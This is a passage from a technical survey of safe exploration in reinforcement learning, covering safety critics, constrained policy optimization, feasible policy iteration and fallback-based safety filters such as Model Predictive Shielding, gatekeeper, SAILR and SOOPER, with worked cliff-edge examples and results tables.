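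In this test they discounted reward but not risk, and they warn that learning may oscillate with this combination. It settled because the learning rate shrank towards zero, but this is weak evidence that the combination is stable, since a shrinking learning rate makes almost any learner settle. However, they got the same policy when they also discounted risk during learning and used the true risk only to choose the weight.

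### How a safety critic works

A table of estimates is impractical for a robot with many continuous joint angles and speeds. A safety critic puts a neural network in its place. Srinivasan and colleagues record each step as a state $s$, an action $a$, the next state $s'$ and the next action $a'$. They then adjust the network so that its prediction $\hat\rho(s,a)$ moves towards the target

$$y=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\hat\rho(s',a'),$$

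where $I(s)$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is now the discount factor for risk. The training error is the squared difference between prediction and target. The target itself contains a prediction, which they take from a delayed copy of the network, so that the target does not shift with every adjustment.

The network learns the probability of failure from only one direct signal, the value of 1 at an unsafe state. Repeated updates carry that value backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led there.

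When the agent acts, it samples several actions from its policy $\pi$ and discards those with an estimated risk above the threshold $\delta$. It chooses among the rest in proportion to the probabilities that $\pi$ gives them:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\propto\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if }\hat\rho(s,a)\le\delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, this action typically steadied the robot but reduced reward for the rest of the run.

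The agent acts with the filtered policy $\bar\pi$, so the critic should predict the risk of $\bar\pi$, which itself depends on the critic. Srinivasan and colleagues train the two together in a pre-training phase where failures do little harm, for instance in simulation. The policy learns from all the data. At intervals, the agent also runs episodes with the filtered policy, and the critic trains on a small store of these recent episodes. In them, cautious actions are followed by the kind of behaviour that the filter enforces, so the critic avoids most of the pessimism that early, near-random behaviour would cause. During this phase the agent favours actions with an estimated risk just under the threshold, because the critic learns most from them about where the boundary lies.

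The agent then moves to a harder task, where failures matter. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy it goes through there keeps its discounted probability of failure within the threshold, on four assumptions:

- The critic is exact for every state and action in its experience.
- An action either cannot lead straight into an unsafe state or does so with a probability above the threshold.
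- The pre-training data cover all the states and actions of the new task.
- Every safe state has an action with some chance of leading to another safe state.

They make these assumptions for the analysis and do not claim that their experiments satisfy them. The second excludes the difficulty at the cliff edge, where one-step risks small enough to pass the threshold add up over time. The fourth is weak, because an action that fails nine times out of ten satisfies it. Their argument starts from a stronger assumption, that a safe state always offers an action whose risk is under the threshold.

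The first assumption is the most doubtful when the policy keeps changing. The procedure that Srinivasan and colleagues list for the new task updates the policy but not the critic. Even a critic that was exact at the end of pre-training would therefore predict the risk of an earlier version of the policy.

The method still did well in simulation. On a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava in only 1% of attempts while learning. A four-legged robot that had already learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second fell in about 5% of attempts while learning to run at 0.4, and a learner without a critic fell about three times as often. On a task where a robot hand turns a cube, the method dropped the cube less often than any other, though the learner without a critic ended with better performance. These comparisons cover only the second phase, so they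 leave out the failures the critic learned from. The threshold also affected the navigating agent's route, which went the long way round the lava at 5% and across the bridge at 20%.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

Designs from the same year differ in how they respond to a rejected action. Srinivasan and colleagues choose another action from the same policy. Recovery RL trains a second policy to reduce risk and switches to it when the critic rates the first policy's action as too dangerous. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, also resample from the same policy, but train the critic to overestimate risk so that it is more likely to err on the safe side.

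They do this by adding a term to the usual training error:

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[\hat\rho(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat\rho(s,a)]\Big),\qquad \beta>0 .$$

The first $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over actions in the recorded data, and the second is an average over actions that the current policy would choose. Training minimizes the expression, so it lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for actions that the policy favours. The two effects cancel for an action that is equally common in the data and under the policy. The estimate therefore rises most for actions that the policy has only recently come to prefer, where an old estimate is least reliable.

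The threshold for a single action also changes during learning. If $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure per run and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous round, an action passes when its estimated risk is at most $(1-\gamma)(\delta-\hat V)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and the 3% limit that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, this threshold is never more than 0.03%. If more than 3% of runs failed in the previous round, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. At each step, the agent draws 100 candidate actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, whether or not any of them passes. It therefore acts more cautiously than the policy alone would. The critic, however, estimates the risk of the policy alone, which is higher than the risk of the agent's actual behavior. This mismatch probably makes the agent even more cautious.

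Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: two navigation tasks with traps, two with a robot arm pushing a block, and one with a four-legged robot walking. They report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with comparable or better task rewards. Two of the methods they compared it with also came close to zero failures, but later in training. Even with the limit set to zero, there were "quite a few failures" at first, before the critic had learned enough. The agent has to fail a few times because it learns what failure is only by failing. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that if the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Failures then become rarer, although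 the total can keep growing.

A critic that overestimates risk can also hold back learning. The policy improves by following the slope of the critic's estimate, which indicates how a small change in an action would change its risk. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that raising all the estimates tends to flatten this slope, so that every action looks dangerous and the slope no longer shows which changes would make an action safer. Their Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates the extra caution where the critic's estimates are uncertain. They measure the uncertainty of each recorded step by how strongly a small change to that step would alter the critic. The extra caution increases with this measure and doubles if the predicted cost is above average. They also adjust the estimates for the most uncertain steps towards those for similar steps with low uncertainty.

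In one navigation task, they compared each critic's map of danger with the true map. The mean squared error of the slope was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for a conservative critic, and 0.10 for theirs. This supports their diagnosis, although the conservative critic was the best of the three at separating safe areas from unsafe ones. The results on whole tasks are less clear. The table gives the average cost per run, which counts safety violations, and the average reward.

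| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary critic: cost / reward | Conservative critic: cost / reward | Uncertain Safety Critic: cost / reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to a goal, easier | 1.0 | 1.02 / 6.60 | 1.03 / 6.56 | 0.96 / 6.55 |
| Driving to a goal, harder | 5.0 | 5.65 / 7.54 | 5.28 / 8.65 | 5.05 / 8.84 |
| Pressing buttons, easier | 5.0 | 5.96 / 5.12 | 5.57 / 5.48 | 6.01 / 6.38 |
| Pressing buttons, harder | 5.0 | 4.04 / 2.48 | 6.49 / 6.45 | 6.32 / 7.69 |
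| Reaching with a robot arm | 5.0 | 3.18 / 1.98 | 3.91 / −1.53 | 3.20 / 3.92 |
| Running robot with a speed limit | 0.1 | 0.32 / 3.19 | 2.71 / 4.13 | 0.20 / 3.76 |

The Uncertain Safety Critic earned the highest reward of the three safety critics on four of the six tasks. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations than an agent with no safety critic, but that figure is for the easier button task, where both other critics had lower costs than the new one. The new critic's average cost exceeded the limit on four of the six tasks, and many of the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between runs. The method seems to lose less reward to caution than its predecessors, but it does not reliably keep an agent within the cost limit.

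### Why the estimate goes stale

The risk estimate lags behind the policy even when the agent has an exact model. Suppose that an agent at the cliff edge knows every probability and has a risk threshold of 5%, and that its critic applies the risk equation once between runs. The agent has been leaving, so the critic correctly estimates the risk of staying once at 1.99%. That is under the threshold, so on the next run the agent stays at every step until it falls. The next update is based on a policy of staying, which raises the estimate to $0.01+0.99\times0.0199=2.97\%$. The agent stays and falls again, then does so twice more as the estimate climbs to 3.94% and 4.90%. It leaves only when the estimate reaches 5.85%. The following update is based on a policy of leaving, so the estimate drops back to 1.99%.

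This agent falls in about four runs out of five, and its risk estimate never reaches 6%. If the critic instead repeated the update until it converged before every run, the agent would still fall in every other run, because it would alternate between the two policies.

Besides updating the critic faster, a learner can limit how far the policy moves between estimates. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, predict the safety cost of a new policy from data that the old one collected. Let $A^{\pi}(s,a)=\rho^{\pi}(s,a)-\rho^{\pi}(s)$ be the extra risk of taking action $a$ once and then returning to the old policy $\pi$, and let $n^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the old policy. If $\rho^{\pi}$ without a state stands for the risk of a whole run, the prediction for a new policy $\pi'$ is, without discounting,

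$$\rho^{\pi'}\approx\rho^{\pi}+\sum_s n^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The equation would be exact if it used the new policy's visits instead of the old policy's. The prediction is therefore wrong when the new policy spends its time in different places, or stays longer in the same ones. In the cliff-edge example, the policy of always leaving has a 1% risk and visits the edge once, and staying once adds 0.99 percentage points. The predicted risk for an agent that always stays is therefore 1.99%. But such an agent visits the edge 100 times on average before it falls, so its actual risk is $0.01+100\times0.0099=1$.

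| New probability of staying at each visit | Risk predicted from the old policy's visits | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10% | 1.11% |
| 0.5 | 1.50% | 1.98% |
| 0.9 | 1.89% | 9.17% |
| 1 | 1.99% | 100% |

The prediction is nearly right for a small change in policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on the method, explains that this holds in general because the prediction matches the true quantity in both value and slope at the old policy. A learner that took small steps and collected new data after each would see the risk rise as it stayed more often. It would stop near a probability of 0.808, the linear program's answer.

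Achiam and colleagues therefore maximise the predicted reward under two constraints. The predicted cost must stay within its limit. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, must also stay below a small number $D$. The policies that satisfy this second constraint form the "trust region". *TRC* (2023) describes how the learner solves the problem approximately at each step by treating reward and cost as linear in the policy's parameters and the divergence as quadratic.

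Achiam and colleagues prove an upper limit on the safety cost after each update. Bharadhwaj and colleagues, who use the same kind of trust region, prove a bound of this type for the probability of failure. Without their terms for sampling error and deliberate overestimation, it is

$$\rho^{\pi'}\le\delta+\frac{\sqrt{2D}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A_{\max},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest average extra cost, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The last term is the harm that a stale estimate can do in the worst case. It shrinks with the permitted change, but only as the square root, so that a policy may move only a hundredth as far if the term is to fall to a tenth. It grows very fast as the discount factor approaches 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $D=0.01$, values chosen here for illustration, the factor in front of $A_{\max}$ is about 1,400. The bound then allows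 an extra five percentage points of risk unless no state has an average extra cost above 0.00004.

The bound helps explain why limiting the step helps, but it is too loose to certify a practical learner as safe. Achiam and colleagues first derived an update with a stronger guarantee, but its steps would have been too small to be useful, so they replaced it with the trust region.

Small steps cause another problem if the initial policy is far from safe. Yang and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised policy may need many updates before it can meet the safety limit. Until then, no policy inside the trust region satisfies the constraint, so the learner reduces cost without improving its reward.

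### Making the safe region grow

Yang and colleagues avoid this with feasible policy iteration, which requires each new policy to be safe wherever the old one was, rather than everywhere. The theory covers finite, deterministic problems, in which each action leads to one known next state and the agent must never violate the constraint.

Each round has three steps. The first computes the expected reward of the current policy $\pi$ from every state, as in ordinary policy iteration. The second finds the policy's feasible region $X^{\pi}$, the states it keeps safe. For this, Yang and colleagues use a function that is zero inside the region and positive outside it. One version is $F^{\pi}(s)=\gamma^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, and a policy that never violates the constraint has $F^{\pi}(s)=0$. This function satisfies

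$$F^{\pi}(s)=c(s)+(1-c(s))\,\gamma\,F^{\pi}(s'),$$

where $c(s)$ is 1 if $s$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ is the state to which the policy leads next. It has the same form as the target of a safety critic.

The third step updates the policy. Outside the region $X^{\pi}$, the new policy takes the action whose next state has the lowest $F^{\pi}$, regardless of reward. Inside the region, it takes the action with the best immediate and future reward among those whose next state is also in $X^{\pi}$.

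The region cannot shrink because every action the new policy takes from a state in $X^{\pi}$ leads to another state in $X^{\pi}$. No state in $X^{\pi}$ violates the constraint, so the new policy is safe from any starting point in the region. Checking an action involves only the state it leads to. The learner never has to predict the new policy's risk, so the circular dependence causes no problem here.

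The feasible region grows because of the rule for states outside it. Suppose home, A, B and a drop are four squares in a row. The first policy stays at home, but it walks from A to B and from B over the drop, so its feasible region contains only home. With $\gamma=0.9$, $F^{\pi}$ is 0 at home, 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B and 1 at the drop. The new policy goes from A to home, and from B to A because 0.81 is less than 1. Both A and B are now safe, even though the new policy moves from B to a square that was unsafe under the old policy. If waiting at B earns a reward, later rounds can send the agent there to wait, because waiting keeps it at B, which is now inside the region.

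Yang and colleagues prove the general version by showing that $F$ does not increase in any state from one round to the next. Its greatest distance from the best possible function shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ per round, so the feasible region approaches the maximum feasible region. In the old region, expected reward cannot fall, because the old action is always still permitted.

The argument requires the risk inside the region to be exactly zero. Suppose the region instead included every state where the old policy's risk is at most 5%. If the old policy is to always leave, the original cliff edge is in the region. Staying returns the agent to the edge unless it falls, so a check that allows a 1% chance of falling would approve staying at every visit, and the agent would stay until it fell. Steps with zero risk can be repeated without adding to the total risk, but the total from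 repeated 1% risks eventually exceeds any limit below 100%.

The guarantee also compares one policy with the next and does not promise safety during data collection. If the first policy is safe almost nowhere, the learner has to find out about the dangerous states somehow. (As the policy improves, failures also become too rare to teach the critic much.)

### Feasible regions and Lagrange multipliers in practice

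For continuous problems, Yang and colleagues replace the exact functions with neural networks and the exact boundary with a cut-off, treating a state as feasible if the network's estimate of $F$ is below 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.99, an exact $F$ below 0.1 would mean that the first violation is at least 230 steps away, but it could still happen. They consider the approximation valid where an agent that can avoid violations for a limited number of steps can avoid them indefinitely.

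The researchers compared the method with four others on four control tasks. Two of the other methods added a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight on risk from primal-dual learning, to the standard reinforcement-learning algorithms SAC and PPO. A third used a safety constraint the researchers wrote by hand. They tested the trained policies on a grid of starting states where the agent could stay safe. The table gives the percentage of test runs with a violation, averaged over three training runs.

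| Method | Following a car | Keeping in lane | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |
| SAC with a hand-written constraint | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model-based controller that ignored safety violated the constraints in 17% to 100% of runs, so the constraints did restrict behaviour. Feasible policy iteration also came close to the reward of a model-based controller that respected the constraints, except in lane keeping, where it improved on random behaviour by only about three quarters as much as that controller did. SAC with a multiplier did slightly better than feasible policy iteration in lane keeping, also without a violation.

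The difference in training was clearest on four small grid worlds, where all the methods could store their estimates in tables. Feasible policy iteration removed an action as soon as its table marked the action as unsafe, and it soon reached zero violations. The Lagrange learner had to keep raising its penalty on risk until the predicted penalty for the action outweighed the reward. It learned more slowly, and its reward and violations oscillated. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the method itself, which guarantees a good policy at the end of training but not along the way. Geibel and Wysotzki's learner limits such swings by changing its weight in only one direction and letting the policy settle after each change.

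These tasks suit feasible policy iteration because they tolerate no violations and are mostly deterministic. They don't test how the method handles a task that allows, for example, a 5% probability of failure and gives more reward for taking some risk. On four robot-navigation tasks with more complex observations, the method's violations during training came close to zero, and its rewards were comparable to or better than the other methods'. The proof does not cover these tasks, because the learner uses an approximate boundary and a randomised policy.

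## Measuring risk against a fixed fallback policy

Fallback risk is measured under a policy that the learner cannot change, so the estimate stays correct however the learner updates its own policy. The agent does not have to predict its later choices, because it can hand control to the fallback at any time.

Suppose the fallback at the cliff edge is to leave. The fallback risk of one stay is 0.0199 whatever the agent does at its next visit, so the estimate is well defined and no longer jumps between two values. But this risk is below the 5% threshold at every visit, so an agent that checks only this number stays until it falls. The estimate does not limit the risk that builds up as the agent keeps postponing the fallback. Many engineers avoid this build-up by requiring the fallback to succeed with certainty. Methods that tolerate some risk need another way to control the total.

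### States from which the fallback can recover

If a model predicts exactly how a robot will move, a filter can simulate the handover and see whether it works. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, describe the states that pass such a test as the fallback's recoverable set. Let $C$ be the states that satisfy the safety constraint, and let $S_0$ be a smaller set inside $C$ that the system never leaves under the fallback $b$, such as the states in which a walking robot stands still. Write $\varphi^b_t(x)$ for the state that the system reaches from $x$ after following the fallback for time $t$. The recoverable set for a time limit $T$ is

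$$\mathcal R^{b}(T)=\{x:\ \varphi^{b}_{t}(x)\in C\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,T],\ \text{ and }\ \varphi^{b}_{T}(x)\in S_0\}.$$

From these states, the fallback brings the system safely to $S_0$ within the time limit and then keeps it there. A simulation of length $T$ is therefore enough to show that the fallback keeps the system safe forever.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) turned this test into a filter. At each step, the filter simulates one action of the learned policy and then up to $N$ steps of the fallback. If the simulated robot reaches $S_0$ without leaving the safe states, the real robot takes the learned action. Otherwise, the fallback acts for that step. The filter can also stop a simulation that takes too long and treat it as a failure, which reduces performance but not safety.

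A robot that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states. If the filter approves the learned action, the next state is recoverable because that is what the filter checked. If the filter rejects the action, the fallback takes the first step of a recovery that works, and the next state is recoverable because the rest of that recovery still works from there. This proof of safety holds for any learned policy, even a neural network that changes at every step, but it requires exact knowledge of how the robot moves.

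Computing the whole recoverable set in advance can take time that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Bastani's filter only has to test the state the robot is about to enter, so it can also handle obstacles unknown beforehand.

Bastani's fallback has two parts. A recovery policy brings the robot towards a point where it can rest safely, and an equilibrium policy holds it there. A running robot, for example, slows down and then stands still. The learned policy takes over again as soon as its next action passes the test, so the robot does not always have to stop completely.

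In Bastani's experiment, a simulated cart had to move to the right while keeping a pole on top of it nearly upright. The learned policy was safe in runs of 200 steps, the length it had trained on. In runs of 1,000 steps it was almost never safe, while the filtered policy was safe in every state that Bastani sampled. (The proof does not strictly cover this cart, because the equilibrium policy relies on an approximate model near the resting point.)

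### When to hand over

Such a filter can stop an agent that was in no danger. For example, a car may be driving in a clear lane while its fallback, changing to another lane, is temporarily unsafe because of a vehicle in between. Continuing straight would be harmless, but the filter rejects it because the fallback could not safely take over one step later. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". They compare Bastani's Model Predictive Shielding with two other filters that use a fallback.

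The gatekeeper filter simulates running the agent's ordinary policy, which this literature calls the nominal policy, for some duration and then switching to the fallback. It tries the longest duration first, then shorter ones. If any of these plans stays safe and ends in $S_0$, the nominal policy continues. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Model Predictive Shielding is the special case that tries only a duration of one step, so gatekeeper accepts every state that Model Predictive Shielding accepts, and sometimes more.

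This flexibility makes the estimate depend partly on the agent's own future behaviour again. Suppose the fallback would work after three seconds of nominal driving but not after one. The plan is safe only if the agent follows the nominal policy for all three seconds. A learner that updated its policy after one second would have to keep using the old version for the other two, or find another safe plan before switching. Model Predictive Shielding avoids this complication because it relies on only one learned action at a time.

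Backup control barrier functions adjust the agent's action instead of choosing between two policies. The filter simulates the fallback from the present state and records the safety margin $h$ at each moment of that run, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It then calculates how the proposed action would change these margins. Each margin must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}+\alpha(h)\ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. A large margin may shrink quickly, but a margin near zero may hardly shrink at all. Among the actions that satisfy these conditions, the filter executes the one closest to the agent's proposal. The fallback itself never has to act.

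| Filter | What it checks | When it intervenes | What it then executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Predictive Shielding | One step of the nominal policy, then the fallback | This plan fails | The fallback |
| gatekeeper | Several durations of the nominal policy, each followed by the fallback | Every plan fails | The fallback |
| Backup control barrier function | How fast the proposed action reduces the margins of a fallback run | A margin would shrink too fast | The closest action that meets the conditions |

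Kim and colleagues tested the filters in two simulated settings. In the first, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it, faster than the robot could move. The fallback was to hide in a pocket in the wall. In the second, a car drove along a clear lane with another vehicle beside it, and the fallback was to move to an empty lane further over. The table gives averages over five trials.

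| Filter | Hallway: time under the nominal policy | Hallway: reached the goal | Highway: time under the nominal policy | Highway: reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | Yes |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | Yes |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | Yes |

In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot entered the pocket once and left as soon as a later handover was possible. Gatekeeper's search for a handover time took about eight times as long as Model Predictive Shielding's single check, but running the simulations in parallel removed the difference.

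Five trials in two settings cannot show how often the advantage would be this large. Both settings include the situation gatekeeper handles best, where the nominal policy is safe but an early handover is not. One of the reviewers, Panagou, also helped develop gatekeeper. However, gatekeeper accepts at least as many states as Model Predictive Shielding regardless of these tests, because this follows directly from the two rules.

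### When the fallback can fail

At the cliff edge, no fallback succeeds with certainty, so these filters would reject every action. A filter can instead accept a small risk at each step, but these risks accumulate. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) trains a fallback purely for safety and uses its expected safety cost to define a set of acceptable states. The filter changes the agent's action as little as possible while keeping the probability of leaving this set below a small limit at each step. If that limit is 1%, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set for 100 steps is only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

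Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, control the total by comparing each action with the fallback. Their method, SAILR, uses the same measure of extra risk as Constrained Policy Optimization, but with the fallback in place of the old policy:

$$A^{b}(s,a)=\rho^{b}(s,a)-\rho^{b}(s).$$

The fallback takes over if this extra risk exceeds a tolerance $\eta$.

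As before, the total risk of a run equals the fallback's risk from the start plus the extra risk added by each of the agent's actions. If $\eta=0$, the filter accepts only actions that add no risk. The filtered agent is therefore at least as safe as the fallback, however many steps it takes and whatever it learns.

Comparing an action with the fallback also gives the agent more freedom than a plain threshold does in states where the fallback is likely to fail. Suppose the fallback fails 60% of the time from the agent's current state. Most actions there have a fallback risk far above a 5% threshold, so a threshold rule blocks them and the agent has to follow the fallback, which will probably fail. SAILR permits any action that is no worse than the fallback, so the agent can look for a safer alternative. The overall guarantee still holds because it depends on the risk at the start of the run,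 not on the risk in every state.

At the cliff edge, one stay adds 0.0099 to the risk of leaving. With a tolerance of $\eta=0$, the filter blocks the stay, and the agent leaves at once with a risk of 1%. With $\eta=0.01$, the filter approves every stay and the agent eventually falls. No tolerance produces the plan of four stays and a departure, because the edge is the same state at every visit and the filter makes the same decision each time. Under Wagener and colleagues' bound, a positive tolerance can add up to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ to the discounted risk, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 allows an increase of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

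During training, SAILR treats each intervention as the end of the run and gives the learner a reward of −1. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then learn to avoid actions that trigger the fallback, and the trained policy can run without the filter. Wagener and colleagues prove that the trained policy's risk exceeds the fallback's by at most an amount set by the filter's tolerance, plus a term for imperfect learning. The reward it may lose relative to the best policy grows with the probability that the best policy would have triggered an intervention.

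Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated robot that earned reward for circling quickly but had to stay in an area smaller than the circle, and on a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. On the runner, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer safety violations during training than the methods they compared it with, including Constrained Policy Optimization, whose final performance it roughly matched. One version used a simple rule that filtered actions based on the runner's predicted height after the next action. It had no violations during training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. The researchers think the rule rejected every available action in some states, so the learner could not find out how to avoid an intervention.

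### Adding up the cost of a run

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, limit the total by keeping track of the cost. Their method, SOOPER, gives the agent a safety budget $d$ for the expected discounted cost of a run. Its fallback is a cautious "prior policy" that comes from a simulator or from recorded data. At step $t$, the agent may take its own action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ only if

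$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k}c(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{t}\,\overline C^{\,b}(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

where $c$ is the safety cost of a step. The sum is the cost of the run so far. The other term, $\overline C^{\,b}$, is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy. To make the forecast pessimistic, SOOPER adds an extra cost wherever its learned model of the surroundings is uncertain. In practice the model is a group of neural networks, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty.

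New data make the model more certain, which reduces this extra cost. SOOPER can therefore permit more actions over time without changing the prior policy. It also rewards the agent for visiting places where the model is uncertain, if the test permits the visit.

The agent practises in its learned model, where a run ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid a handover only when it can do better itself. SAILR's fixed penalty of −1 does not depend on what the fallback would earn. Wendl and colleagues also object that SAILR's performance guarantee depends on interventions becoming rare, without conditions that ensure they do.

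With high probability, SOOPER provably keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. The reward it loses while learning, compared with the best safe policy, also provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Both guarantees require strong assumptions. The prior policy must meet the budget under every model that the initial knowledge allows, and its expected cost must be no higher than the best policy's in *every* state. The environment must also respond smoothly to the agent's actions, with random disturbances that follow a normal distribution.

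The cliff edge shows how the test depends on the choice of cost, although it does not meet these conditions. Suppose a fall costs 1, nothing else has a cost, and the budget is 0.05, without discounting. The cost so far remains zero until the agent falls, so the total is $0+0.0199$ at every visit and every stay passes the test. As with the budget in *Sauté RL*, setting each action's cost to its 0.01 chance of a fall would instead produce the plan of four stays and a departure.

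Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with prior policies trained under slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on every task, and it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did so. The other methods, SAILR and two standard algorithms for constrained problems, started from the same prior policies. SOOPER also stayed within the limit on a task with only camera images as input, and on one where the prior policy came from two million recorded steps. These costs are averages over batches of runs, usually 128, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

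SOOPER was then trained directly on a real remote-controlled race car, starting from a prior policy that came from a simulator. The car had to reach a point behind three tyre obstacles, while receiving 60 commands per second and reacting with some delay. In five repetitions, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward and satisfied the safety constraint throughout learning. This is better evidence than another simulation because the prior policy had to work despite unintentional errors in the simulator.

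### Fallbacks learned before exploration

When engineers have no reliable fallback, they can train one. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) first trains a safety policy in simulation, where it can start from any state and failures do no harm. The safety policy then stays fixed while a separate policy learns to reach many goals. It can help with all of them because balancing a pole or a drone works much the same way wherever the goal is.

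The risk measure is the time that the safety policy would need to return to a safe region, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. The measure jumps to its maximum if the system is too close to a failure. The safety policy takes over when the measure exceeds an upper threshold. Control returns to the exploring policy when the measure for its next action is below a lower threshold.

Four safety policies were trained on a cart that balances a pole, and each was used for three exploration runs of 500,000 steps. One policy led to no mistakes, while the worst led to more than 25. On a simulated drone, no run of the safest version had more than seven mistakes in a million steps, and some had none. An ordinary learner made far more mistakes on both tasks, but on the cart it reached about 98% of its goals, compared with about 70% for the safe explorer.

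All the failures on the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. Just before a typical failure, the risk-estimating networks disagreed strongly, which suggests that the safety policy had seen little of that situation in training. The switching rule may also have contributed, because it decides on a takeover by rating the safety policy's next action, whereas Model Predictive Shielding tests the state the explorer's action would lead to.

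Lowering the upper threshold from 70 steps to 30 removed all the mistakes, but the agent reached few of its goals. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest switching earlier when the networks disagree, and continuing to train the safety policy during exploration. A fixed fallback protects the estimate from changes in the learner, but both the estimate and the fallback can still be wrong in states their training hardly covered.

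### Poor fallbacks and how to improve them

An agent that measures risk against a fallback can do only what the fallback could rescue it from. Suppose the fallback at the cliff edge leaves clumsily and falls with probability 0.05. The estimated risk of one stay is then

$$0.01+0.99\times0.05=0.0595,$$

which is above the threshold, so the filter blocks even a single stay. An agent that stayed once and then left carefully would have a risk of only 1.99%. The extra caution comes entirely from the fallback.

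In an extreme case from Bastani's experiment, the fallback had no recovery policy and could only hold the cart and pole near a resting point, so every recoverable state was close to one. The filter was still perfectly safe, but the cart hardly moved. With a good fallback, the restriction can be small. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, found that for many practical problems a good fallback's recoverable set is close to the largest set that any policy can keep safe. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) derives bounds on how far gatekeeper's results fall short of the best possible ones, and examines how the shortfall depends on the fallback and its target set.

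A poor fallback makes a plain threshold too strict, but it makes a comparison with the fallback, as in SAILR, too lenient. If the fallback falls with probability $p$, one stay adds $0.01(1-p)$ to the risk. This is 0.0099 for the careful fallback and 0.0095 for the clumsy one, so a tolerance of 0.0097 would block the stay when the fallback is careful and allow it when the fallback is clumsy.

The usual reply is that the fallback has to stay fixed only while the agent relies on it, so engineers can replace it with a better one between rounds of data collection. Wagener and colleagues show how to do this with the estimates the agent already has. In each state, the new fallback takes the action with the lowest fallback risk under the old one. At the cliff edge, leaving carefully has a fallback risk of 0.01, leaving clumsily 0.05, and staying once 0.0595. The new fallback therefore leaves carefully,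 which lowers the estimate for staying once to 0.0199. The circular dependence does not return, because the fallback changes only to reduce risk and never to gain reward.

With a plain threshold, however, the better fallback makes this agent less safe. The threshold ruled out staying when the fallback was clumsy, but with the careful fallback it permits staying at every visit, so the agent stays until it falls. Improving the fallback therefore helps only if something else limits the total risk, such as a comparison with zero tolerance or a running total of the risk already taken.

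Engineers can also keep several fallbacks and use the one with the lowest estimated risk in each state. A new fallback then doesn't have to be better than the others in every state. But the risk estimates have to be very accurate. In Wagener and colleagues' bound, errors of up to $\varepsilon$ in these estimates can add $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ to the discounted risk of a run. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 percentage points could add about two percentage points.

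If the estimates are exact, repeated improvement leads towards the safest possible policy. The fallback risk of that policy is the best-case risk. Wagener and colleagues prove that a filter based on it leaves the agent the most room to explore among the rules that keep risk as low as possible.

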